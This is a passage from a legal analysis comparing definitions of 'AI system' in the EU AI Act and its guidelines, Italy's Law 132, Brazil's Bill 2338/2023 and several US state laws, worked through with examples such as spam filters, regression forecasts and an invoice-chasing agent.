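Groß gives examples for each factor. An autocorrect function with a fixed list of typing errors scores low on development, while a spelling checker that learns from users scores high. A route planner that reroutes around traffic jams creates something new in use, while one that always returns the shortest path on a stored map does not. A tax calculation has one right answer, while a credit rating involves judgement about how to weigh income against payment history. ChatGPT scores high on all the factors and is clearly AI, while a booking system that runs on fixed business rules scores low on all of them and clearly isn't.

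The approach has an advantage over the guidelines because it does not consider age or performance. It also treats AI as a matter of degree, which suits the mathematics. Mixed cases remain difficult. The frozen spam filter scores high on development and low on know-how in use, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a newsletter is spam. A company needs a yes-or-no answer, but for complex systems Groß can only recommend assessing each component and documenting the reasoning.

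Two weeks after the Commission published its guidelines, Wendehorst and Nessler warned at a webinar that its approach could wrongly count spelling and grammar checkers as AI (European Law Institute, *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems*, 2025). Tatjana Evas, a Commission official, replied that feedback would continue to inform the framework and that the Commission was committed to refining the guidelines. When it published them, the Commission had also promised to update them in light of practical experience (European Commission, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025).

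The version that the Commission adopted in July 2025 does not support this. It repeats word for word the sentences on basic data processing, long use and performance that ICCL had quoted in February. In November 2024, Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn, both members of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission how the definition distinguishes AI systems from simple statistical procedures. Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025) judged that the Commission's eventual answer left many questions open.

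### Three systems put through the test

Three examples are a spam filter that its maker froze before release, the ice-cream shop's regression, and an AI agent that a company tells to chase its unpaid invoices. The agent searches the accounts database, finds the right contact at each customer, writes and sends e-mails, and keeps notes for next month.

| Element | Spam filter | Sales forecast | Invoice agent |
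|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | yes | yes | yes |
| Autonomy | yes, it sorts each e-mail by itself | yes, it calculates the forecast by itself | yes, it takes many steps without asking |
| Adaptiveness (optional) | no | no, until the shop fits the line again | arguably, through its notes |
| Objectives | explicit: few sorting mistakes | explicit: a small squared error | the user's request, plus goals implicit in training |
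| Inference | yes, it learned its weights | disputed | yes, its model learned from text |
| Outputs | decisions | predictions | content and decisions |
| Influence | it moves mail between folders | it affects what the shop orders | it changes inboxes and records |
| Result | AI system | uncertain | AI system |

The forecast is harder to classify than the spam filter. Suppose the shop's fitted line predicts sales of 20 + 6x ice creams at x °C, or 170 at 25 °C. Both numbers in the formula came from data, which under recital 12 should be enough for the forecast to count as AI. But the Commission excludes a dashboard that shows "sales trends over time", and it lists forecasts of a store's daily sales among its trivial predictors, at least where they work by estimating an average. A line that responds to temperature will beat the average on very hot and very cold days, so the performance test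 may not exclude it.

The shop could also use the same line to describe last summer's sales, to predict tomorrow's, or to let software order stock automatically. The calculation is identical each time, but the guidelines would put the first use outside the definition and leave open whether the others fall within it. The answer matters little to the shop, because forecasting ice-cream sales is not a high-risk use. But if the forecast is an AI system, the shop must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, as Article 4 of the Act requires of providers and deployers of every AI system.

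The agent fits the EU definition more easily than the forecast does. The Commission gives language models that learn to predict the next piece of a sentence as an example of machine learning, so the agent clearly meets the inference requirement. Its e-mails are content and its choice of whom to write to is a decision, both of which the definition lists as outputs.

The objectives element is slightly harder to apply, because the company stated the overall goal but never told the agent to find each customer's finance manager first. Such intermediate goals fit the guidelines' idea of an implicit objective, because an observer can deduce them from the agent's behaviour. Under the 2019 wording, which refers to "human-defined objectives", a lawyer would have had to argue that they derive from the company's request. The agent and the spam filter both meet the definition, and none of the seven elements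 covers how many steps a system takes or which databases it can change.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, did not change the definition in Article 3(1). According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, the Omnibus changed Article 3 only by rewriting the definition of "safety component" and adding definitions of small and mid-sized companies. Other parts of the Omnibus, though, affect how the Article 3(1) definition is read.

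A new Annex XIV to the AI Act sorts AI systems by technology. Independent bodies that check high-risk products before sale will use its codes to show which kinds of system they are competent to assess. One code covers symbolic AI, expert systems and systems based on "search and optimisation", and another covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". So a list of techniques has returned to the Act, five years after the Commission proposed to define AI by one. The codes apply only to products that already meet the definition in Article 3(1), so the new list does not decide what counts as AI. But it shows that lawmakers assumed some search programs and some agents meet that definition.

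The Omnibus, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also revises a rule on data for high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". This rule would be pointless if every AI system learned from data. Expert systems therefore remain within the definition, and the problem of distinguishing their rules from ordinary ones remains too.

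One passage of the guidelines is out of date because of the Omnibus. In a footnote to its remark about long-used systems, the Commission says that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 benefit from a grace period. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the main duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The cut-off for the grace period has moved with them. A system loses the grace period if its maker significantly changes the design, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office with a ten-year-old regression model would need to know by then whether the model is AI.

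### No ruling yet

No court or authority appears to have published a decision applying Article 3(1) to a disputed product. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies cases C-806/24 and C-245/25 as the first at the EU's Court of Justice to invoke the Act. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Smith thinks neither can succeed on that basis yet.

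A question from a Bulgarian court bears more directly on the definition. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) reports that the court has asked whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that automatically simulates a road accident from data that an expert enters. The expert's role would not stop the software from being autonomous, since it produces the simulation by itself. The difficulty is probably whether it infers how to generate its output. If programmers wrote all the physics into the software, it follows rules that people defined. If they trained part of it on data to make the calculation faster, the Commission would still exclude it as an aid to physics-based simulation. Shrishak, who calls that exclusion baffling, presumably would not. The EU court could also avoid the issue by deciding that simulating accidents is not a high-risk use.

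## How did Italy and Brazil adapt the international wording?

Italy's Law 132/2025 adopts the EU definition by referring to Article 3(1) of the AI Act. The drafters of Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 instead wrote out their own definition, which let them change the OECD and EU wording. The two methods may cover exactly the same products at first, but they diverge when somebody amends the original or a court has to decide what one of its words means.

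### Why Italy dropped its own definition

Italy's parliament gave Law 132 its final approval on 17 September 2025, and it took effect on 10 October. The official journal's text, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), deals with definitions in Article 2, which has four parts:

- an *AI system* is whatever Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines;
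- *AI models* are whatever Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines;
- *data* gets a definition of its own, "any digital representation of acts, facts or information" and any collection of these, including recordings;
- for everything else, the reader should turn to the definitions in the AI Act.

The government's original bill, from May 2024, did not refer to the AI Act for these terms. *Le definizioni nella legge italiana* (Burelli, 2026) prints the abandoned definition of an AI system, which is nearly word for word the Italian version of Article 3(1). Both have *sistema automatizzato*, "automated system", where the English has "machine-based system", and both have *deduce* where the English has "infers". To deduce something usually means to reason from premises to what must follow, which fits an expert system's chained rules better than a spam filter's learned weights. An Italian court could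 not give the difference much weight, because all the language versions of an EU law are equally authentic and judges have to reconcile them.

Copying made sense in May 2024, when the AI Act had no official number for an Italian statute to cite. It became a legal problem once the Act came into force. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and the EU's Court of Justice objects to national laws that reproduce its text, because readers may mistake an EU rule for a national one. Burelli calls such reproduction unlawful. The European Commission also sent Italy a detailed opinion on the bill, which may have prompted the change, but the rule against reproduction was a sufficient reason for it.

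Burelli thinks even the reference is superfluous, since Article 3(1) of the AI Act already applies in Italy without an Italian statute. That is true for the duties in the AI Act itself, but less convincing for the crimes and professional duties that exist only in Italian law, where something has to link the words "AI system" to a meaning. The link to the new crimes is also weaker than it could be, because Article 2 of Law 132 defines terms "for the purposes of this law", whereas those crimes are in the criminal code, which Law 132 amended. A defence lawyer could argue that the definition therefore doesn't cover them, though a court would probably still use the EU definition, because Law 132 created both the crimes and the reference.

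### The gaps around models and data

Law 132 takes its definition of "AI models" from Article 3(63) of the AI Act, which defines general-purpose AI models. Developers train these on large amounts of data, and they can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Act doesn't define AI models in general, so "AI models" in Law 132 means "general-purpose AI models", yet the law uses the two phrases as if they were different. Burelli finds "AI models" in four articles and "general-purpose AI models" in Article 3, and sees this as a potential source of legal uncertainty.

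One of the four articles, on public procurement, lets state purchasing platforms favour suppliers of AI systems and models that keep strategic data in Italian data centres. Under a literal reading, a model that can only spot cracks in photographs of bridges would not count as an AI model there. This probably matters little in practice, because a working product built around that model would still be an AI system. Burelli traces the confusion to the first draft, which defined models broadly enough to include general-purpose ones. But that draft also required a model to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", so it would have excluded the crack detector too.

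Italy's definition of data draws heavier criticism. The AI Act separately defines training, validation, testing, input and several other kinds of data, and takes its definition of personal data from the EU's data protection regulation. Burelli argues that adding a catch-all definition invites fragmentation and obscures which rules come from the EU. Italy's wording matches the definition in the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 and Data Act of 2023. Italy borrowed it without naming the source, a practice it had given up when defining AI systems.

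### Would the Italian definition follow an EU amendment?

Article 2 of the Italian law cites Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 by number, without adding "as amended". Italian lawyers distinguish a fixed reference, which adopts another text as it stood at the time, from a moving one, which includes later changes to that text. If the EU changed the definition of AI in Article 3(1) of the regulation, a fixed reference would leave Italy with two definitions, the old one in its own law and the new one in the regulation.

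There is a reasonable case for the fixed reading, because the drafters cited a specific point of a specific regulation in Article 2. Elsewhere in Law 132, in a passage on university courses, they wrote "as defined by European rules", which plainly refers to whatever the rules are at the time.

The moving reading, under which Italy's definition follows EU amendments, still seems better. Article 1 requires officials and judges to interpret and apply the whole law in conformity with the AI Act, which would become difficult if the law kept a definition the EU had abandoned. Italy's Constitutional Court has also tended to treat a reference as fixed only where the legislature clearly meant to freeze the text. The moving reading is harder to apply in criminal law, because the Italian constitution reserves the creation of crimes to national legislation, and a wider EU definition would widen several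 Italian crimes without a vote in the Italian parliament. A court might apply the amended definition to professional duties but hesitate to apply it where someone could go to prison. Even if the court applied it there, the wider definition could not cover conduct from before the change.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus did not change Article 3(1), but it rewrote the EU definition of "safety component", which Italian law adopts through the general reference at the end of its Article 2. That term helps to decide which AI systems are high-risk. Since September 2026 Italy has had a crime that applies only to high-risk systems, so the EU change could affect the scope of that crime.

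### What Italian law attaches to the word "AI"

Law 132 borrows the AI Act's definition without its sorting by risk, so several of its rules apply to every AI system, however harmless:

| Rule | What it does when an AI system is involved |
|---|---|
| Law 132, Article 13 | lawyers, architects and other professionals must tell clients which AI systems they use |
| Law 132, Article 17 | lawsuits about how the system works go to a full tribunal |
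| Criminal code, Article 61 | a judge can increase the sentence for any crime if the AI was an insidious means, hindered defence or made the consequences worse |
| Criminal code, Article 294 | deceiving people about their political rights carries two to six years in prison, up from one to five |
| Criminal code, Article 612-quater | harming someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or voices carries one to five years |
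| Civil code, Article 2637 | market rigging carries two to seven years, up from one to five |

A lawyer whose e-mail passes through a trained spam filter uses an AI system in the EU sense. Read literally, Article 13 requires the lawyer to explain the filter to clients, though nobody is likely to enforce that. Under Article 3(5), Law 132 creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. This seems hard to reconcile with Article 13, unless Article 3(5) covers only the people who build and supply AI and not the professionals who use it.

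Article 17 can change which court hears a minor dispute. Suppose a customer sues over a faulty heating controller worth €200. If the controller follows a fixed timetable, the case belongs to a justice of the peace, who hears small claims. If the controller learned the household's habits from data, the case probably goes to the tribunal. The parties may need a machine learning expert to determine where to file.

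More is at stake in criminal cases. A faked compromising photograph injures the victim in the same way whatever tool made it, but Article 612-quater covers it only if the tool counts as AI. Someone who makes the picture with an image generator commits the offence, while someone who fakes it by hand with a brush tool does not, although other offences such as defamation may apply. Older photo editors that fill a hole by searching the rest of the picture for matching patches and copying them in are harder to classify. They learn nothing from data, but the Commission's list of AI techniques includes search methods.

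Regression also matters in financial crime. A person who spreads false information about an unlisted company might use a program with hand-written rules, or one that fits a logistic regression to past data and picks the investors most likely to react. The regression might add two years to the maximum prison term if it makes the program an AI system, which depends on one of the least clear sentences in the Commission's guidelines. Criminal courts are supposed to resolve such doubts narrowly, since people have to be able to know in advance what the law punishes. An Italian judge could therefore rely on the exclusions that critics of the guidelines attack. That reading would help a defendant who used a regression model, but it would harm applicants in a dispute over welfare payments.

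An Italian judge could also put the question to the Court of Justice. That court has long accepted questions about EU concepts that national law borrows, as long as the national law refers to them directly and unconditionally. A deepfake or market-rigging trial in Italy could therefore lead to an authoritative ruling on Article 3(1), even though the AI Act created neither crime.

### The 2026 decrees

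Law 132 left much of the detail to the government, which issued two decrees in the autumn of 2026. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) summarises Legislative Decree 160, in force since 30 September. It adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code, which covers two kinds of conduct:

- **Leaving out required safeguards.** Anyone who fails to adopt the technical safety or human oversight measures prescribed for a high-risk AI system, and so endangers life or safety, faces one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to the security of the state.
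- **Tampering.** Anyone who unlawfully alters a high-risk system faces two to six years, or three to ten where state security is at risk.

The decree also helps people who sue over damage. They can get access to the system's technical documentation, and the court presumes that a breach of the rules caused the harm. They can sue near home and claim directly against the insurer.

Article 437-bis borrows a second threshold by requiring prosecutors to show that the system is high-risk as well as AI. This avoids the spam filter problem, but it also ties an Italian crime to an EU timetable. If the "prescribed" measures are the ones in the AI Act, most of them don't become compulsory until 2 December 2027, and the part of the crime about missing safeguards may cover little before then.

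Legislative Decree 179 adapts the rest of Italian law to the AI Act. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026) dates the decree to 7 October, and it took effect on 23 October. The draft that the government sent to parliament again defined terms by reference, applying the definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act, Article 2 of Law 132, and the main Italian statutes on banking, securities and insurance. To find out what "AI system" means under the decree, a bank's lawyer would go from the decree to Law 132 or straight to the AI Act, and then to the Commission's guidelines.

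### Brazil's three attempts

Brazilian drafters have rewritten their definition about as often as the international models changed. In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed Bill 21/2020, which defined AI through objectives "defined by humans", as the OECD then did. The bill also named the three groups of techniques that the European Commission had put in its annex five months earlier, but only as examples. It excluded automation that only follows preset parameters and cannot learn to perceive and interpret its surroundings.

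The Senate did not adopt that bill. A commission of jurists wrote a new draft, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023. Its definition closely resembles the compromise that EU governments reached in December 2022, including the pairing of machine learning with logic. The Senate changed the definition again before passing the bill on 10 December 2024, when both the OECD's revision and the AI Act were available.

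| Part of the definition | Bill as introduced, May 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "different degrees of autonomy" | the same |
| Adaptiveness | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Objectives | "a given set of objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Techniques | machine learning, or logic and knowledge representation, or both | none |
| Inference | "designed to infer" how to achieve the objectives | "infers" how to generate results from the data or information it receives |
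| Outputs | predictions, recommendations or decisions | "in particular" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| What the outputs affect | the virtual or real environment | the virtual, physical or real environment |

The change to "explicit or implicit" removed any suggestion that somebody must give the system its goals. The 2023 wording was already looser than the 2021 bill's, because "given" does not specify who gives them. The 2023 list of outputs was closed and left out "content", so six months after the release of ChatGPT, a program that writes essays arguably fell outside Brazil's draft AI law. The new list includes "content", and the words "in particular" make clear that its items are only examples.

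Leaving adaptiveness out of the Brazilian bill's definition does not reduce its coverage, since adaptiveness is optional in the EU text. But the definition then does not mention that some systems keep changing, so the bill's drafters have to address that in the duties.

Two small departures may be improvements. The Senate dropped "designed", so a manual program that a customer later automated would be easier to classify in Brazil than in the EU. "Data or information it receives" also fits the frozen spam filter slightly better than the EU's "input", since a set of data could include the labelled examples from training. It's not clear that the senators intended either effect. The last row of the table suggests that they were partly assembling existing phrases, since "real" comes from the OECD's 2019 text and "physical" is the word that later replaced it.

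### Where the Brazilian bill stands

The bill has been with the Chamber of Deputies since 2025. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported in June that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had ruled out an immediate vote. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the bill, had not finished his report, and Motta wanted agreement with the Senate first. That agreement matters in practice because, under the Brazilian constitution, any amendment by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate.

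Congress postponed the vote in July until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) still described the bill as under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached. The Chamber does not appear to have voted by early December. The Senate's definition is therefore the latest that either house has approved, and it is not law. The bill will probably survive the change of legislature in February 2027, because the Chamber archives most unfinished bills at that point but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate.

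PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende 'Lei Viva' para IA* (2026) reported that Ribeiro argued in Lisbon in June for a "living law" on AI. A law that regulators can update would suit the subject. It is harder to see how the definition of AI could be updated this way, because regulators who could change what counts as AI could change who has to obey the law.

### When an "AI agent" is a company

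Bill 2338/2023 uses the term *agentes de inteligência artificial*, "artificial intelligence agents", for people and organisations, not software. In the 2023 text these agents were the suppliers and operators of AI systems. In the Senate's text they are the developers, distributors and deployers. The usage follows Brazil's 2018 data protection law, in which "processing agents" are the parties who control or carry out the processing of personal data.

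Brazil's bill calls a company that uses an AI system an "artificial intelligence agent". The term was unremarkable in 2023, but *agente de IA* has since become the ordinary Portuguese name for a type of software. If a company uses such software to chase unpaid invoices, the bill treats the company as the agent and the software as an AI system. The bill's penalties for "artificial intelligence agents" include fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. Readers who know only the newer meaning could mistakenly think these penalties apply to the software.

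Courts are unlikely to take "AI agents" to mean machines, because the definitions require a natural or legal person. Confusion is more likely in translations, headlines, company policies and the debate about responsibility. The sentence "AI agents answer for the damage they cause" could describe ordinary company liability or legal personhood for machines. The EU avoids the problem by calling the regulated people and companies "operators", and Brazil could still switch to a similar word before the Chamber votes.

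The word *agente* causes a milder version of the same problem in Italian. Law 132 required the government to write rules on criminal responsibility that take account of how much control the *agente* really has over an AI system. In Italian criminal law, the *agente* is the person who commits the act. The borrowed definition treats autonomy as a yes-or-no matter with a very low minimum, whereas here a person's degree of control affects how far they are to blame.

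### What each method costs

Italy's reference to the EU AI Act's definition also brings in recital 12, the Commission's guidelines, any later amendments if the reference covers them, and eventually the rulings of the Court of Justice. A company that sells the same product in Milan and Munich can therefore do its analysis once. But Italian judges also have to use the guidelines' unclear passage on regression in criminal trials, though the Commission wrote it with product regulation in mind. Readers of Law 132 also have to open another statute to learn what AI is.

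A country that copies a legal definition has to interpret it for itself. Brazilian statutes have no recitals, so the Senate's definition would come with nothing like recital 12 of the EU AI Act to explain "infers". Regulators, led under the Senate's text by the data protection authority, would have to interpret the word first, and then the courts. They could use that freedom well. For example, many lenders still calculate credit scores with logistic regression, and a Brazilian regulator could declare that such scores count as AI, regardless of the European Commission's view of the technique. Until it did, companies would not know whether the law covered those scores.

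Definitions also change as they are copied, and this has already happened in Brazil, where two public bodies have adopted their own before Congress has passed an AI law. The electoral court's 2024 rules on campaign advertising define AI by logic, knowledge representation or machine learning, much as the 2023 bill did, and tie it to objectives "previously defined". The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, adopted a definition in 2025 that is close to the Senate's but replaces "infers" with "processes". Almost any program processes data, so this change removes most of what separates AI from ordinary software and makes it hard to exclude even a spreadsheet.

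## Which assumptions do US state laws keep, and which do they drop?

American states borrowed from the same OECD wording as Italy and Brazil but cut more of it. The federal definitions of AI place few duties on private companies, so states that wanted such duties wrote their own definitions. Colorado, Illinois, California and Utah did so in 2024, and Texas followed in 2025. Colorado has since abandoned its definition, and a law that doesn't define AI will replace it on 1 January 2027.

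The definitions of AI in Colorado, Texas and Illinois law all keep objectives and inference but leave out the OECD's words on autonomy and adaptiveness. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined an AI system as a machine that has some objective, "explicit or implicit", and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. Texas used the same sentence in House Bill 149, in force since 1 January 2026. Illinois's House Bill 3773, which amended the state's civil rights law from the same date, has a close variant.

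| Definition | Autonomy | Adaptiveness | Objectives | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, AI system (2024) | absent | absent | required | required |
| Texas, AI system (2025) | absent | absent | required | required |
| Illinois, AI (2024) | absent | absent | required | required |
| California, AI (2024) | mentioned, with no minimum | absent | required | required |
| Utah, AI (2024) | absent | absent | absent | absent |
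| Utah, generative AI (2024) | "limited or no human oversight" | absent | absent | absent, but the system must be "trained on data" |
| Colorado, automated decision-making technology (2026) | absent | absent | absent | absent |

California's Assembly Bill 2885 put one definition into several of the state's codes. It describes AI as a system, whether engineered or machine-based, that "varies in its level of autonomy" and is able to infer how to generate outputs. A court would almost certainly take "varies" to mean that AI systems differ from one another in autonomy. On that reading the phrase excludes nothing, since every system has some level of autonomy, even if the level is zero. Read literally, the phrase requires each system's own autonomy to vary, so a frozen spam filter, whose autonomy is constant, would not be AI in California. The OECD had reworded its own definition less than a year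 earlier to prevent this literal reading.

Utah's general definition is the shortest. It covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, which is roughly the OECD's 2019 definition without its reference to objectives. A thermostat meets it, because it decides when to fire the boiler, which warms a real room. This breadth has less effect than it could, because Utah's main disclosure duties apply to generative AI, which the state defines separately.

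### What leaving out autonomy changes

Dropping autonomy probably brings in little extra software. The European Commission reads nearly every system that infers as autonomous, so the only likely additions are tools that learned something from data but work entirely under a person's manual control. One example is a drawing program that smooths shaky lines with weights it learned from thousands of sketches. Under the EU definition, a lawyer could at least argue that the program isn't autonomous because the user draws every line and so controls the output, but that argument would not help in Texas, where the definition has no autonomy element.

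The larger effect of omitting autonomy is on how courts can later narrow a definition. If the EU definition proves too broad, judges could read "autonomy" as requiring more independence. Judges in Texas and Illinois can rely only on "infers", which separates learned rules from hand-written ones but doesn't measure how much a system does by itself.

These states therefore need other terms to keep ordinary software out of their rules. Texas mostly relies on the purpose of the developer or deployer. House Bill 149 bans developing or deploying an AI system in order to encourage self-harm or crime, infringe constitutional rights, discriminate unlawfully or produce sexual images of children. A spam filter is an AI system in Texas, but these bans don't apply to its maker unless the maker has one of those aims.

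Colorado's 2024 act used three nested terms:

- A **high-risk** AI system was one that made a consequential decision, or was a substantial factor in making one.
- A **consequential decision** had a material legal or similarly significant effect on someone's access to, or terms for, education, jobs, loans, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.
- A **substantial factor** was an AI output that helped in making the decision and was "capable of altering" the result.

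A lender's scoring model met all three, while a spam filter did not meet the second. However, the privacy law blog Byte Back pointed out that one section applied beyond high-risk systems. It required companies to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. Because that section relied on the broad definition alone, a shop whose website search box learned its rankings from past clicks would have had to consider whether the notice rule applied.

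Businesses evidently understood that terms other than "AI system" set the limits of the Colorado act. In December 2024 BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, proposed changes that left the definition of an AI system alone but narrowed "consequential decision" to decisions "made by a deployer" that actually resulted in someone getting or losing something. A later bill in the Colorado General Assembly was likewise meant to soften the act by changing the definitions of "algorithmic discrimination" and "developer".

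### Human likeness in definitions of generative AI

Utah's 2024 definition of generative AI requires a system to learn from data, interact with a person through text, sound or images, and generate "non-scripted outputs similar to outputs created by a human", with limited or no human oversight. In 2025 the legislature narrowed the interaction requirement to systems designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer.

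Utah's definition relies on imitation, but it is more practical than the imitation definitions in the 2018 defence act because it concerns the output rather than the thinking behind it. A judge can compare a machine's message with a person's. Human likeness alone is not enough, since the system must also be trained on data and produce unscripted output. ELIZA meets neither of these conditions, because it learned nothing from data and took its replies from a script.

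Because of the condition about oversight, the same software can clearly meet the definition in one use but not in another. Suppose a furniture shop in Salt Lake City lets a chatbot answer customers unsupervised at night, but has an employee read and approve each reply during the day. The chatbot clearly meets the definition only at night. That arguably suits the duty, which is to tell customers who clearly ask that they are dealing with AI, since a person is involved during the day. But Utah doesn't say how much oversight is more than "limited". An employee who approves a reply every four seconds provides some oversight, and the shop would have a reason to argue that it is enough.

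Illinois defines generative AI as a system that can produce outputs that "simulate human-produced content" when it receives human prompts. California's 2024 law on training data defines it as AI that produces synthetic content that "emulates the structure and characteristics" of the data it learned from. A model that generates artificial radar images of storms for training forecasters fits California's wording because it emulates its training data. It fits the Illinois wording badly because real radar images aren't made by people. This makes little difference in Illinois, where the model would still meet the general definition of AI, which names generative AI only as an example.

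Colorado's chatbot law is the only one of these state laws whose definition contains the word "adaptive". The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) defines a conversational AI service as a publicly accessible AI system that mainly simulates human conversation "through adaptive textual, visual, or aural communications". Here "adaptive" describes the communications, so the definition does not require the system to be adaptive in the OECD's sense. A chatbot that never changes after release still adapts its replies to what the user types, so the word probably excludes only recorded messages and fixed menus.

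### How Colorado gave up defining AI

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act in May 2024, and its duties were to begin in February 2026. The legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026, but it faced pressure to go further and later replaced the act. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay parts of its own act. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both Colorado acts, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive".

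A court challenge by xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, added urgency. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

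The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and replaces the 2024 provisions, but nearly all of it, including the repeal, takes effect on 1 January 2027. On a strict reading, the 2024 definition has therefore stayed in law for six months after the old duties were due to begin, though nobody has enforced it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's challenge could still delay the new act.

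The legislature removed the term "AI system" and built the new act on *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT). Its definition of ADMT closely follows a draft by the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026). ADMT is technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.

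Removing the definition may have left a gap, because the chatbot law in the same part of the statute still relies on the words "artificial intelligence system". The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, capitalise every term that the statute or the rules define, but they print "artificial intelligence system" in lower case. This suggests that the department sees it as an ordinary phrase with no statutory meaning. The missing definition makes no difference for a chatbot built on a language model, but it could matter a good deal for one that picks its replies from a hand-written decision tree.

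### A definition without inference

Leaving inference out of a definition changes its scope much more than leaving out autonomy. A landlord's program that deducts ten points for each late payment and rejects applicants below sixty contains no learned rule, so it would probably not have been an AI system under Colorado's 2024 act. It is automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under the new definition, because it processes personal data and computes a score that guides a decision about a person. The new definition covers both expert systems and ordinary software if they score people, so it avoids the problem of telling them apart, which the European Commission never solved.

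A definition this broad would cover even a loan officer's pocket calculator, so the Colorado General Assembly exempted fourteen kinds of technology, including calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers and spam filters. The 2024 act had a similar list, but unlike the new one, it did not exempt a listed technology that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

One exception still depends on technique. Spreadsheets are exempt if they need human analysis and don't use "machine learning, foundation models, or large language models", none of which the act defines. If an employer uses a spreadsheet's built-in function to fit a trend line to past employees' records, then applies it to new applicants, whether this is ADMT depends on whether regression counts as machine learning. Readers of the EU guidelines disagree on the same question.

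Another exception covers a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions and whose acceptable use policy forbids them. But the text refers to intention "by a person", and in Colorado's consumer law, as Byte Back notes, "person" includes individuals as well as companies. A recruiter who pastes 400 CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking arguably intends the forbidden use. The chatbot would then be ADMT when the recruiter uses it, but its developer, who marketed it for something else, would owe no documentation.

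The definition covers so much software that two other terms have to narrow it. The act imposes its duties only on *covered* ADMT, meaning ADMT that someone uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Consequential decisions still concern education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or public benefits, but no longer legal services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and "affects the outcome", whereas the 2024 act required only that the output be capable of altering the result. Colorado's test now depends on a tool's actual effect rather than its capability, a distinction that also divided the courts over autodiallers.

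The new wording is still hard to apply. Say an employer averages a tool's score with the interviewers' score and hires above 70:

- Ana gets 50 from the tool and 80 from the interviewers. The average is 65, so she is rejected, and without the tool she would have been hired.
- Ben gets 50 from the tool and 40 from the interviewers. The average is 45, and he would have been rejected either way.

The tool plainly affected Ana's outcome. Whether it affected Ben's depends on how much weight a court gives to the rest of the sentence, which counts "scoring" and "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made" as ways of affecting an outcome. On that wording Ben is probably covered, since his score was part of the process. The Colorado Department of Law seems to favor this reading. Its August draft gives a score weighted equally with interviewers' scores as an example of what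 an employer must disclose to an unsuccessful candidate, and the example includes no check on whether the score changed the result. This reading is also more workable, because otherwise an employer would have to reassess every rejected candidate without the tool to find out whom to notify.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) invited comments on whether "ADMT" was clear enough and how to separate it from tools that only summarise or organise information. The August draft referred back to the statute for the meaning of ADMT. A revised draft of 6 October addressed the companion terms, with a presumption about material influence and a provision on trivial factors. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making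 Technology Act*, objected that the presumption went beyond the statute. This objection, like BSA's argument two years earlier, was about the companion terms.

### One hiring tool in Illinois and Colorado

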